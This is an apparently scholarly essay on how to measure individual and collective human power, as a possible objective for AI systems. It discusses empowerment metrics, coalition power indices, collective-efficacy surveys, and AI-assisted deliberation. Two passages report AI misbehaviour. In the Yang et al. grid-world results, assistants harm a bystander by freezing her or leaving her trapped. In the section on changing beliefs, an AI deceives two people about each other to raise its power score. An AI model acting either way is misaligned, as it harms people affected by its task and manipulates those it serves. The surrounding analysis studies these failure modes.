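*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) explains ζ by comparing a choice between two certain results with a choice between two coin tosses. The tosses put four results within reach, each with a probability of one half. If ζ is 1, both choices give a sum of 2 and a score of 1 bit. If ζ is 2, the tosses give 4 × ¼ = 1, a score of 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham think the certain choice gives more power, so they require ζ > 1.

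The suggested value of 2 makes the scale symmetric. If there are *k* possible results, a person who can pick any of them scores log₂ *k*, someone who always gets the same result scores 0, and someone who gets a random result whatever she does scores −log₂ *k*. A negative score therefore means that the outcome is uncertain and mostly outside the person's control.

The third step combines everyone's scores:

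*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*),

where the sum runs over people and ξ (xi) sets the aversion to inequality. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each, so that *P* is 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits and the other rises to 10, *P* falls slightly below 0. However much the second person gains, it cannot make up for the first person's last yes-or-no choice. If ξ is 2, even unlimited gains by three other people with 1 bit each could not make up for it. The AI then combines *P* over future moments and tends to choose actions that raise the result. It stops short of maximizing fully, in case the measure misses something important about power.

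Heitzig and Potham prove that the formulas for *I* and *P* follow from lists of axioms, apart from the values of ζ and ξ. One axiom requires that adding an unreachable goal leave a person's score unchanged. Some experimental evidence also suggests that the approach works for one person. In the 2025 paper, a simulated robot trained on an earlier version of the measure shared a small grid world with someone behind a locked door. In all five runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way without knowing where the person wanted to go.

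### Influence and attainment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove how attainment and empowerment are related. They use an intermediate quantity, goal revelation, which is the information an observer would gain about a person's goal by watching what happens. The four quantities always come in this order:

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information her actions carry in practice ≤ empowerment.

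High individual power therefore guarantees a certain amount of goal revelation and at least as much empowerment, but the reverse is not guaranteed. As in the earlier example of the seven useless switches, a person can have a lot of empowerment and reach none of her goals.

Goal revelation can mislead too. Suppose a lift takes people from the lobby to the floor they choose 90 percent of the time and otherwise gets stuck. Then someone swaps the wires of its two buttons. An observer who knows about the wiring still learns 0.9 bits about each passenger's choice, but her chance of reaching the floor she chose falls from 90 percent to zero.

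Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 50,000 random situations, each with eight actions and five possible results. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. In each group of 50 situations, empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same situation 58 percent of the time, and goal revelation and the floor 42 percent of the time. The disagreements were usually mild. The situation with the highest floor ranked on average in the top 4 percent for goal revelation. But every possible result in these simulations was also a possible goal, so useless influence could not arise. The measures would probably disagree more in real environments.

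The same paper proposes monitoring how much power users of an AI system keep by comparing how often they reach their goals with how often they would by chance. If there are four possible goals and users reach theirs 90 percent of the time instead of the 25 percent expected by chance, their behaviour reveals at least 1.37 of a possible 2 bits of information about their goals. The proof supports measuring how often people reach their goals instead of how much influence they have, but it covers only one person and one AI, so it doesn't show how to combine several people's scores.

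### What a sum of two scores can fix

A combined score is most useful when an AI serves one person but also affects others. In the grid-world experiments by Yang and colleagues, an assistant often lowered a bystander's empowerment while helping a user. Both people walked around a five-by-five grid to goals that moved once reached, and the empowerment scores covered the next three moves. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than she would have had with an assistant that acted at random. Each row covers 100 layouts.

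| What the assistant can do | It maximizes the user's empowerment | It infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants were not always more harmful. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference that it could stop by freezing her. The other assistant's calculation already assumed that she moved at random, so it had less reason to freeze her. Some of the harm came from doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left her there because the user never had a goal in that corner.

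Training the assistant on the sum of both people's scores, the remedy described earlier, gives it a reason to free her. Bystanders also reached more of their goals overall with this training, but the user did worse. Yang and colleagues gave the two people equal weight and note that no weighting is obviously correct. They add that an assistant with many bystanders would need to know what each of them can do, which may be unrealistic.

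Yang and colleagues credit their "joint empowerment" to van der Heiden and colleagues, but the earlier measure of that name is the capacity of everyone's actions taken together, not a sum of each person's empowerment. The experiment could not have shown the difference, because only the assistant can move boxes and the two people have no task that needs both of them. So it is not evidence that a sum would protect people's ability to act together.

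### Where groups drop out

Heitzig and Potham's measure leaves out groups at two points. The first is in the calculation of capability, which averages other people's behaviour over all the goals they might have. If each of a worker's nine colleagues is independently equally likely to want a raise or not, there is only a 1 in 512 chance that all nine want it. But coordination capacity, like Ingham and Lovett's test, is about the case where all nine do.

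The second point is an axiom that Heitzig and Potham call individualism, which requires the total to depend only on individual scores. Two workforces whose members have the same scores must then have the same total, even if only one of them could organize a strike.

Suppose 1,001 citizens settle a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and each is equally likely to want either answer. A citizen gets her way 51.3 percent of the time, so with ζ = 2 her score is about −0.93 bits. If one citizen becomes a dictator and decides alone, she scores 1 bit, while the other 1,000 get their way half the time and score −1 bit each. With ξ = 1, the total falls only from −10.90 to −10.97, and it would fall even less in a larger country. The individual scores are accurate, since one vote in 1,001 has little influence. But the total barely changes when the citizens lose the power to decide the question together.

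### Scoring the ten workers

The score can even move in the wrong direction, as the example of the ten workers shows. Suppose each worker is equally likely to have the goal "raise" or "no raise". Anyone who wants the raise strikes, and wages rise if at least seven strike.

As in the earlier coin-toss calculation, the chance of a raise is 25.4 percent if a worker strikes and 9.0 percent if she does not. Her capability is therefore 0.254 for "raise" and 0.910 for "no raise". With ζ = 2, her individual power is

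log₂(0.254² + 0.910²) = log₂ 0.893 ≈ −0.16 bits.

The workers now bind themselves to a rule that all ten will strike if at least six vote for it. Someone who wants the raise needs five of her nine colleagues to vote for it, which happens half the time. Someone who wants no raise gets her way unless at least six colleagues vote for a strike, so her capability is 382/512, or 0.746. Her individual power is now

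log₂(0.5² + 0.746²) = log₂ 0.807 ≈ −0.31 bits.

The score has fallen, although any six workers can now get the raise and none of them risks striking alone.

If nobody in a workforce trusts the others enough to strike, the chance of a raise is 0 and the chance of no raise is 1, whatever a worker wants.

| Situation | Capability for "raise" | Capability for "no raise" | Score if ζ = 1 | Score if ζ = 2 |
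|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody dares to strike | 0 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Everyone who wants the raise strikes | 0.254 | 0.910 | 0.22 bits | −0.16 bits |
| All ten strike if six vote for it | 0.5 | 0.746 | 0.32 bits | −0.31 bits |

Each improvement in the workers' ability to act together raises the score if ζ is 1 and lowers it if ζ is 2. The effect reverses at a ζ of about 1.5. Heitzig and Potham's axioms rule out a ζ of 1 but allow any higher value, so they do not determine whether the score rises or falls. With the value Heitzig and Potham recommend, the paralysed workforce has the highest score of the three.

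This happens because squaring gives more weight to changes in the larger number. The voting rule adds 0.246 to a worker's capability for "raise" and takes 0.164 from her capability for "no raise", so the plain sum goes up. The squares change by +0.186 and −0.272, so their sum goes down. Squaring favors reliability, and the voting rule makes "no raise" less reliable. A worker who was almost sure to get no raise if she wanted none now depends on how nine colleagues vote.

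Influence and attainment also diverge here. If a worker is equally likely to vote either way, her choice carries 0.035 bits of information about wages before the rule and 0.047 bits after it, so her influence grows. But the uncertainty that remains once her choice is known grows more, from 0.63 to 0.91 bits, and a ζ of 2 penalizes it heavily. The formula treats her colleagues' votes as random, which may be fair for her position as an individual but does not reflect the control the workforce has gained over its pay.

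These scores are negative partly because the example has only two goals, both about the final result. In Heitzig and Potham's full measure, the present state of the world always counts as a goal already attained, which keeps scores from falling below zero. With that goal included, the three scores for ζ = 2 become 1, 0.92 and 0.85 bits, and they still fall as the workers organize.

### How coordination can enter individual scores

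A defender of individual measures can reply that the example's list of goals is too narrow because it again leaves out what workers could do with the extra money. Suppose each worker can reach two goals whether or not she gets the raise, and two more only if she does. Workers whose goals need the money support a strike and the others do not, so each colleague is again equally likely to be on either side. With ζ = 2, the sum inside the logarithm is 2 plus twice the square of her capability for "raise". Her score is 1 bit if nobody dares to strike, 1.09 bits if everyone who wants the raise strikes, and 1.32 bits under the voting rule. Organizing now raises the score, even with the recommended ζ.

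The defender can also point out that each person's capability depends on the model of how others behave. If people come to expect each other to drive on the right, each is more likely to arrive safely, and everyone's score goes up. Heitzig and Potham write in the 2025 paper that they made the measure depend on a model of human decisions partly to give the AI a reason to improve coordination and cooperation.

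Coordination can also give individuals new actions. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes that countries pass laws promising to cut emissions if others do. In its example, country A promises 1 gigatonne of cuts for every 2 gigatonnes cut worldwide, up to 10 gigatonnes a year. Countries B, C and D each promise 8 if the worldwide total reaches 30. Together they reach 34, so all four promises take effect. Without D's law, the others could reach only 26, so B and C would not have to cut anything, and then neither would A. Once the other three laws are in place, D can therefore raise total cuts from zero to 34 gigatonnes by passing its own.

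The theory behind these pledges is stronger than the evidence from simulations. Heitzig had already proved that, under certain conditions, players who make such pledges can reach stable agreements that no group of them could improve on by itself. When Heitzig and colleagues simulated the pledges with AI agents in a simple game, the results were significantly better than without negotiations but fell short of the agreements the theory predicts. Their results in a more detailed climate model were inconclusive. The simulations also assumed that every country keeps its promises.

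The workers' pledge to strike only once seven have signed works in a similar way. If they held back only because they feared striking alone, everyone who wants the raise would sign, and the workforce would move from the first row of the table to the second. The pledge does change individual scores, but the direction again depends on ζ and the list of goals.

Like the example of the two climbers, this defence refutes the strong form of the thesis but not the weak form, because the same change in coordination capacity can raise or lower the score. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort scores, for instance if one goal appears on the list in many more variations than another. The defence also relies on the model of behaviour to solve the hardest problem. The AI has to predict whether workers who want a raise would trust each other enough to strike, which is most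 of what anyone would need to know to measure their coordination capacity.

### Changing what people believe about each other

Because individual scores depend on how people expect each other to behave, an AI might raise the total by changing those expectations. Heitzig and Potham warn that the AI might give people false beliefs about one another. In the 2025 paper's example, two people each decide whether to cooperate. The table shows one person's chance of reaching her only goal, and the other person's chances are the same.

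| | The other cooperates | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| She does not | 1 | 1/6 |

If each correctly predicts the other's choice, exactly one of them cooperates. That person has a 1/3 chance of success, and the other is certain to succeed. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the total is −3.32 bits. If the AI instead convinces each of them that the other will not cooperate, both cooperate, because a 1/3 chance of success is better than 1/6. Each then has a 3/4 chance of success, and the total rises to −1.83 bits.

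The two people could do just as well by making a binding agreement to cooperate. The total would again be −1.83 bits, so it gives the AI no reason to help them agree rather than deceive them. Yet people know they can rely on each other after making an agreement, but may trust each other less after finding out they were deceived.

Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the AI for any gap between what people believe about each other and what its own model predicts. This would discourage such lies and encourage the AI to share what it knows about how others are likely to behave. But the penalty is added to the measure of power, which by itself does not distinguish between the two methods.

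### Scoring groups by shared goals

Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that a designer could instead score any group by its capability to attain collective goals, and then base the total on the scores of groups. They do not develop the idea, but it can be applied to the ten workers. When the ten share a goal, the calculation no longer averages over what each worker's nine colleagues might want. If nobody dares to strike, they can only get "no raise", and the group's score is log₂(0 + 1) = 0 bits. Under the voting rule they can get whichever result they all want, and the score is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. The voting rule therefore raises the group's score whatever the value of ζ.

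The ten also have 1 bit without a voting rule if everyone who wants the raise strikes. But the rule can raise the scores of smaller groups. Without it, six workers who want the raise need at least one of the other four to strike, which happens 15 times in 16. With it, their six votes are enough. If ζ is 2, the rule raises this group's score from 0.91 bits to 1 bit.

Scoring every group is impractical, since even 30 people form more than a billion groups. The footnote also doesn't specify how to combine the scores. Heitzig and Potham's formula for the total gives the most weight to whoever has the least power, which makes sense for individuals. If applied to groups, it would give the most weight to random collections of strangers with no common aim or reason to organize.

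## Measures that count coalitions

In elections and strikes, each possible coalition either wins or loses, so a group's score can be the share of coalitions that win. This is simpler than a score based on everything the members might want. The sociologist James Coleman proposed the measure in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), though most later work cites the version he published in 1971.

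### Coleman's power to act

Suppose each member of a group votes for or against an action, and every combination of votes is equally likely. Coleman's power to act is the share of combinations that lead to action:

*A* = *w* / 2ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of members and *w* is the number of winning coalitions. For the ten workers, *A* is 176/1,024, or about 0.17, the same as the chance of a raise in the earlier coin-toss example. If a raise took all ten workers, *A* would be 1/1,024. If one striker were enough, it would be 1,023/1,024.

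Leech (2002), in *The use of Coleman's power indices to inform the choice of voting*, explains that equal likelihood reflects each member's right to vote either way, so *A* describes the rules rather than predicting how people will vote. Coleman found that the original rules of the UN Security Council left it nearly unable to act. A decision required seven of eleven votes, including those of all five permanent members, and only 2.8 percent of possible coalitions met this requirement. After the Council grew to fifteen members and the requirement rose to nine votes, the share fell to 2.6 percent.

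Coleman also defined two powers for individual members. A worker's power to prevent action is the share of winning coalitions that would lose if she left. Her power to initiate action is the share of losing coalitions that would win if she joined. The better-known Banzhaf index is the chance that her choice decides the outcome when her colleagues choose at random whether to strike. All three use the same 84 cases, in which exactly six of her nine colleagues strike.

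| Measure for one worker | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power to prevent action | 84 / 176 winning coalitions | 0.48 |
| Power to initiate action | 84 / 848 losing coalitions | 0.10 |
| Banzhaf index | 84 / 512 combinations of colleagues | 0.16 |

The Banzhaf index is the same number as the worker's average empowerment when she knows what her colleagues will do.

The difference between the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it came up when governments designed the International Monetary Fund. The United States wanted major decisions to require four-fifths of the votes, which would give it a veto. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, objected that the rule would limit American power to initiate action as much as it increased American power to prevent it. Leech's calculations support him. Under the 85 percent majority that the Fund later required for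 special decisions, the United States had complete power to prevent action and almost no power to initiate it.

A group's power to act can also change a lot while its members' relative power hardly changes. Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union*, studied decisions that need the support of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the population. About 13.2 percent of possible coalitions can pass a proposal. Other thresholds would raise this to 20.8 percent without changing any country's share of power by more than 3.5 percent of its current value. The shares are measured with the Shapley-Shubik index and always add up to 1, so their total would not change.

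### The chance that a coalition forms

Coleman's measure gives ten close friends and ten strangers the same score. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and Mertens (1987), in *A Measure of Aggregate Power in Organizations*, developed a more general measure that can take account of how likely people are to join. They started from five axioms:

- Symmetry: exchanging people's names does not change the score.
- Null agents: adding someone who never affects the result does not change the score.
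- Linearity: if a lottery chooses between two sets of rules, the score is the average of the two scores, weighted by their chances.
- Monotonicity: the score does not fall if every coalition becomes at least as likely to win.
- Normalization: the possible scores range from 0 to 1.

Only one kind of formula satisfies all five:

*F* = Σ *p*(*S*) *v*(*S*),

where the sum runs over all coalitions *S*, *p*(*S*) is the chance that exactly those people join, and *v*(*S*) is the chance that they win if they do. Symmetry restricts *p*(*S*) further. Each person must join independently with the same probability α (alpha), although α itself may be uncertain. A coalition of *s* people then forms with probability α^*s*(1 − α)^(*n*−*s*), averaged over the possible values of α.

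Coleman's measure is the case where α is one half. d'Aspremont and colleagues show that this value follows if any large group acts whenever its rules require less than half the votes, and gets stuck on at least one issue whenever they require more. These are reasonable assumptions about a legislature with a broad agenda. But for a workforce considering a strike, α depends on how much the members trust each other.

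The table shows how the ten workers' score changes with α. The last column adds up their individual chances of being pivotal.

| Chance that each worker joins | Group's score *F* | Sum of ten chances of being pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 1.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 2.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.45 |

If a union raises each worker's chance of joining a strike from 0.7 to 0.9, the strike goes from likely to nearly certain, and the group's score rises. But the total of the individual scores falls by more than four-fifths, because a worker's choice decides the outcome only when exactly six colleagues strike, and that is now rare.

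The group's score measures coordination capacity only if α is the chance that a worker would join a strike when all ten want the raise enough, as in Ingham and Lovett's test. If α is instead the chance that she will strike next month, a contented workforce with a strong union gets a low score.

Letting α vary also captures people's tendency to respond to the same events. Suppose α is 0.9 when workers have just seen another strike succeed and 0.3 when they have seen one fail, and the two are equally likely. The score is then 0.50. If α were always 0.6, the average number of strikers would be the same, but the score would be 0.38.

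### Identifying the organized group

Symmetry makes the formula simple, but it prevents the score from reflecting which people are organized. Suppose a delivery firm employs ten drivers and ten clerks. One contract raises wages if at least seven drivers strike, and another raises them if at least seven clerks do. Swapping the drivers and clerks turns one contract into the other, so the two must have the same score. But suppose the drivers have a union and would each join a strike with probability 0.9, while the clerks would each join with probability 0.3. The chance of a raise is then 99 percent under the first contract and 1 percent under the second.

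Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues (2013) point out that in real parliaments, parties of the extreme right and extreme left hardly ever form a coalition without a party from the centre. A measure that treats parties with the same number of votes alike does not capture the centre's advantage.

The formula still holds without symmetry. In the proof by d'Aspremont and colleagues, other axioms give each coalition a weight that works like a probability, and symmetry only makes the weights equal for coalitions of the same size. Dropping symmetry means estimating *p*(*S*) separately for each coalition, and the firm's 20 employees form more than a million. If they joined independently, 20 probabilities would be enough, one for each person. But organizing usually makes people's choices depend on each other, for example through a strike ballot.

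### Limited communication

A map of who can talk to whom is a simpler way to distinguish coalitions. The economist Roger Myerson used one in *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (1977). In his model, two members of a coalition can cooperate only if a chain of communication links connects them without passing through anyone outside the coalition. A disconnected coalition can achieve only what its connected parts can achieve separately.

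Suppose a strike by the ten workers succeeds only if it includes at least seven people who are connected in this way.

| Who can talk to whom | Winning coalitions out of 1,024 | Power to act |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can talk to everyone | 176 | 0.17 |
| One organizer can talk to the other nine, who cannot talk to each other | 130 | 0.13 |
| The workers stand in a line, and each can talk only to her neighbours | 20 | 0.02 |

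The map also shows how vulnerable a group is. If the employer dismisses the organizer in the second row, the remaining nine have no links, and none of their coalitions can win. If all nine could talk to each other, 46 of their 512 combinations would still win.

For ten people, a map of who can talk to whom has only 45 possible links, so it takes much less information than a separate probability for each of 1,024 coalitions. But it is much cruder, since people who can talk may still distrust each other, and hearing the same news may lead people to act together even when they can't talk.

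### What a coalition can guarantee

Coalition logic lists what each group can achieve instead of combining these abilities into a single number. The computer scientist Marc Pauly developed it in papers including *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (1999). A statement of the form ⟨*C*⟩φ means that coalition *C* can guarantee the result φ whatever everyone else does. Any seven of the ten workers can guarantee a raise by striking, any four can prevent one by staying at work, and a group of three can do neither.

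Such statements could help a designer check whether a new rule would take a power away from some group. However, standard coalition logic makes simplifying assumptions, and *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) removes three of them: that every coalition always has an available joint action, that separate coalitions' available actions can always be carried out together, and that everyone's actions taken together have only one possible result. The second assumption fails if either of two unions could book the only hall in town for the same evening, since they can't both book it.

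Like joint capacity, even the more general version treats seven strangers the same as seven union members.

### Dividing a group's power among its members

The total of the members' Banzhaf indices can fall as a group becomes more able to act. Among ten workers, if the number of strikers needed for a raise drops from seven to five, the total rises from 1.64 to 2.46. If it drops to one, the total is only 0.02, even though any group of one or more strikers now wins. Haimanko (2019), in *Generalized Coleman-Shapley indices and total-power monotonicity*, argues that if a total is to represent collective power, it should never fall when more coalitions become winning.

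The Coleman-Shapley index, which André Casajus and Frank Huettner introduced in 2019, meets this requirement. For the ten workers, it works as follows:

1. Toss a coin for each worker to decide whether she takes part.
2. Put those who take part in a random order.
3. Count along the line until there are enough people to win. The last person counted is pivotal.

A worker's score is her chance of being pivotal. One worker is pivotal whenever at least seven take part, and none is otherwise, so the ten scores of about 0.017 add up to the group's power to act, 0.17. Haimanko's version calculates each worker's chance over only the cases in which she takes part. This doubles every score, but the total still rises and falls with the group's power to act.

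Haimanko also allows chances of taking part other than one half. The method extends to groups in which some coalitions are more likely to form than others. We draw a coalition according to those chances, put its members in a random order and find the pivotal member. The scores then add up to the chance that the coalition wins. This chance is *F* without the symmetry axiom.

A per-person sum can therefore match a measure of coordination capacity exactly, which refutes the strong form of the thesis more directly than the earlier examples. The sum also satisfies Heitzig and Potham's requirement that the total depend only on individual scores. But as with their measure, predicting who would act together is the hard part, so the individual scores help divide the power but don't help measure the total.

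### Voting blocs

Organizing can also increase one group's power while reducing everyone else's. *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) studies groups whose members agree to cast all their votes for whatever most of them prefer. Suppose five people decide a question by majority vote and each is equally likely to vote yes or no. Each is pivotal when the other four split evenly, which has a chance of 0.375, so the five chances add up to 1.875. If three of them form a bloc, each member is pivotal when the other two members disagree, which has a chance of 0.5. The two outsiders are never pivotal. The total falls to 1.5, even though each bloc member's chance has risen.

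Gelman gives similar results for nine voters.

| Arrangement | Each bloc member | Each outsider | Sum of nine scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocs | none | 0.273 | 2.46 |
| One bloc of three | 0.391 | 0.156 | 2.11 |
| One bloc of five | 0.375 | 0 | 1.88 |
| Three blocs of three | 0.250 | none | 2.25 |

Once one bloc of three has formed, the six outsiders can raise their scores from 0.156 to 0.250 by forming two more. Everyone then has less power than with no blocs. Gelman compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by doing something that leaves everyone worse off if they all do it.

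Beyond a certain size, adding members to a bloc can also reduce each member's power. Leech and Leech (2004), in *Voting Power and Voting Blocs*, calculate this power by multiplying a member's power within the bloc by the bloc's power in the whole assembly. In a legislature of 100 people without blocs, each person scores about 0.08. If a single bloc forms, its members score highest when there are 13 of them, at about 0.19 each. If a rival bloc of 40 already exists, the best size is 49, and each member scores only 0.11.

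The total falls because the outsiders lose more influence than the bloc's members gain, but it does not show who gained. Coleman's power to act doesn't either. Before the bloc forms, any three of the five voters can win, which makes 16 winning coalitions out of 32. Afterwards, any two members of the bloc can win, which also makes 16. The power to act is therefore one half both times, and only the list of winning coalitions shows the change.

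These scores are also a poor guide to what people who want the same thing gain by acting together. A bloc of three gives its members more influence if each is between 21 and 79 percent likely to vote yes. If each is 90 percent likely to vote yes, joining cuts a member's influence almost in half, because the other two rarely disagree. Gelman concludes that like-minded voters don't gain voting power by forming blocs. But it would be a mistake to infer that workers who all want a raise gain nothing by forming a union.

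### Collective efficacy in Chicago

Researchers can also ask people whether those around them would act together. In 1997, Robert Sampson, Stephen Raudenbush and Felton Earls published a study of collective efficacy, which they defined as neighbours' trust in each other and willingness to step in for the common good. They surveyed 8,782 residents of 343 Chicago neighbourhoods, each with about 8,000 people.

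Five questions asked how likely neighbours were to act if, for example, children were spray-painting a building or the city threatened to cut the local fire station's budget. Five more asked whether neighbours trusted and helped each other. The two sets of answers were strongly correlated across neighbourhoods (0.80), so Sampson and colleagues combined them.

Residents of the same neighbourhood often disagreed, and differences between neighbourhoods accounted for only 21 percent of the variation in their views. Their average answers still distinguished neighbourhoods well. The reliability of these averages, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.80 with 20 respondents per neighbourhood and 0.91 with 50.

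Sampson and colleagues then compared neighbourhoods while controlling for poverty, immigration and how long people had lived there. An increase of two standard deviations in collective efficacy was associated with 30 percent lower odds that a household had experienced violence and a homicide rate about 40 percent lower. The association with homicide weakened but remained after they controlled for earlier homicide rates, to account for the possibility that violence itself makes people afraid to step in. Collective efficacy predicted violent crime better than friendships or membership of local organizations did.

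The survey covered one city at one point in time, so it cannot prove that collective efficacy reduced violence. Maxwell, Garner and Skogan (2018), in *Collective Efficacy and Violence in Chicago Neighborhoods*, reanalysed the archived data and confirmed nearly all the main findings. This makes errors in the original analysis less likely but adds no evidence from new neighbourhoods.

The questions are useful for measuring coordination capacity because they ask what neighbours would do if a problem arose. A quiet neighbourhood can therefore score highly even if nobody has had to step in recently. The score averages individual answers, but it does not add up each person's own power, since each resident describes what the others would do. The score also applies only to particular tasks, as neighbours who would stop a fight may be unable to organize a rent strike.

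### The costs of counting coalitions

The number of possible coalitions doubles with each new member. The EU Council's 27 countries can form about 134 million, and 100 people can form more than 10³⁰. When only the number of participants matters, a computer can count coalitions by size instead of listing them. It can also estimate the result from a random sample. With 10,000 random combinations of the ten workers, the estimate of their power to act would usually be within 0.01 of the true value.

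Researchers can use surveys and voting records to estimate how likely each coalition is to form, a task that sampling does not help with. *Mostly Sunny*, a forecast for research on voting power, describes methods ranging from those that deliberately ignore people's preferences to those that estimate them from such data. Petróczy and Csató mention a model of the EU Council that excludes some coalitions because of the European Commission's role in setting the agenda.

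Past turnout can also show whether people act independently. Leech and Leech note that Coleman used variation in the number of yes votes for this purpose. In the earlier example, the workers' shared chance of striking was either always 0.6 or equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. Both cases averaged six strikers, but the variance was 2.4 in the first and 10.5 in the second. That difference would be easy to detect after a few dozen strike calls, though few workforces have that many.

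Anyone using these measures also has to decide which results count as success. Coleman gave the example of farmers whose land borders a stream. Any one of them can pollute it, so ten farmers have a power to act of 0.999 if the action is polluting. If stopping the pollution takes at least six votes, their power to stop it is 0.38. Raising the share of winning coalitions without considering what they would win could therefore make harmful actions easier.

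## AI that helps large groups of people act together

A simple illustrative model shows why cheaper communication should weaken the link between a group's size and its failure to act, as Lupia and Sin argued. Suppose a group has *n* members who would each gain *b* from a joint action. Organizing has a fixed cost *F*, plus a cost that grows with the square of the group's size because each member may have to deal with all the others. The group gains from organizing if

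*nb* > *F* + *cn*².

The table uses a fixed cost of $50 and two values of *c*.

| Group | Total gain | Cost if *c* is $0.01 | Cost if *c* is $0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 firms gaining $100 each | $300 | $50.09 | $50.00 |
| 1,000 tenants gaining $1 each | $1,000 | $10,050 | $550 |

The firms can organize profitably at either value of *c*, but the tenants only at the lower one. When *c* is $0.01, no group whose members gain $1 each can organize profitably, because small groups can't cover the fixed cost and large ones spend too much on dealing with each other. When *c* is $0.0005, any such group with 52 to 1,948 members can organize profitably.

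The tenants could also do this without better technology. Suppose they live in 20 buildings of 50 people, and each building chooses a representative. With *c* still at $0.01, dealings within the buildings cost $500 and dealings among the representatives cost $4. With the fixed cost, the total is $554, almost the same as after the twentyfold fall in *c*. This is the advantage of Olson's federations, and it means the model exaggerates how much large groups depend on cheap communication.

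The model's most important omission is free riding, since each tenant would rather let the other 999 pay than contribute her own 55 cents. It also leaves out tenants' doubts about whether others will join, their fear of eviction, and anything the landlord might do with the same tools.

### Evidence from social networks and mobile phones

The best evidence on easier communication comes from older technologies. The early history of VK, Russia's most popular social network, provides a better test than simply comparing the protest rates of users and non-users, who may differ in many ways. VK's founder first invited fellow students at Saint Petersburg State University, and the network then spread faster in the cities those students came from.

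Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, used this accident to study 625 cities during the December 2011 protests over electoral fraud. They controlled for how many students each city had sent to the university a few years earlier or later, and estimated that 10 percent more VK users raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 percent.

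Enikolopov and colleagues found that VK increased support for the government, which is evidence against the idea that it had this effect by spreading criticism of the government. Cities had fewer protests when their users were split between VK and Facebook, although the difference was significant only in larger cities. News of the fraud was common on both networks, so the split should have mattered little if information were the main cause, but it would matter if people used the networks to arrange protests together. VK also had an effect only above a certain level of use, which fits Granovetter's account of thresholds.

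The three economists later found that they had used the wrong coordinates for 58 cities. Their *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* (2023) reports that correcting the straight-line distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg made the estimates too imprecise to be useful. The two distances were almost perfectly correlated, which made their effects hard to separate from the effect of the founder's classmates. The economists prefer driving distances, which give increases of about 4.3 points and 18 percent. The 95 percent range for the first figure runs from about 1.6 to 11.6 points, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its existence.

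In Africa, frequent lightning damages phone equipment and slows the spread of mobile coverage. Manacorda and Tesei (2019), in *Liberation Technology*, used this link to estimate the effect of coverage on protests from 1998 to 2012. When economic growth fell by 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23 percent more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none. Coverage had no effect when the economy was doing well, or on average over the period.

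Surveys also showed that people were more likely to protest when others did. If the share of fellow citizens protesting rose by 10 percentage points, each person's chance of protesting rose by about 6.5 points. Cantoni and colleagues found the opposite in Hong Kong, so easier access to news about turnout could encourage protest in one place and discourage it in another. People with phones seemed to respond more strongly to the economy and to other protesters. Microeconomic Insights' *Liberation Technology*, a summary by the same two economists, attributes about half of the total effect to better information and half to better coordination.

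Phones probably also made people better able to protest in good years, when few had a reason to. Counting protests would miss this ability, just as counting strikes misses the power of workers who could strike but are content.

### Reaching agreement

Phones and social networks carry messages, but people still have to read them and work out what they agree on. If 1,000 people each speak for three minutes at a meeting, the meeting lasts 50 hours and takes 50,000 hours of their combined time. If each person instead spends 20 minutes writing down their view and rating a few draft statements, the total is about 333 hours. The time spent in the meeting grows with the square of the group's size, while the time spent writing and rating grows only in proportion to it. AI that can read everyone's views and draft the statements could therefore remove the squared term as well as lower *c*.

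The best-known test of such a mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Small groups of people in the UK considered political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age. The process had four steps:

1. Each person wrote down an opinion privately.
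2. A language model drafted possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them.
3. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes and showed the group the most popular drafts.
4. Members criticized the winning statement, and the system revised it.

Across the experiments, which had 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Agreement within groups also rose by about 8 percentage points. Revised statements took account of minority criticisms while still reflecting the majority view.

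This is good evidence that AI can help small groups find wording they can accept. The comparison with humans is less impressive than it sounds, because the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The groups were also far smaller than a town or a large workforce. Participants risked nothing by agreeing with a statement, whereas workers who agree that pay is too low still have to decide whether to risk their jobs over it.

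AI can also make it easier for people to follow public issues. Timour Kosters's *AI and the Cost of Democratic Coordination* cites a survey in which only 9 percent of Americans had attended a public meeting about a local issue in the previous year. In 97 Massachusetts cities and towns, people who took part in planning meetings were more likely to be older, male and homeowners. Kosters suggests that an AI agent could tell a busy parent that the school board is about to cut after-school arts, summarize both sides and help her register a view. This could make participation more representative if the agent describes the issue fairly.

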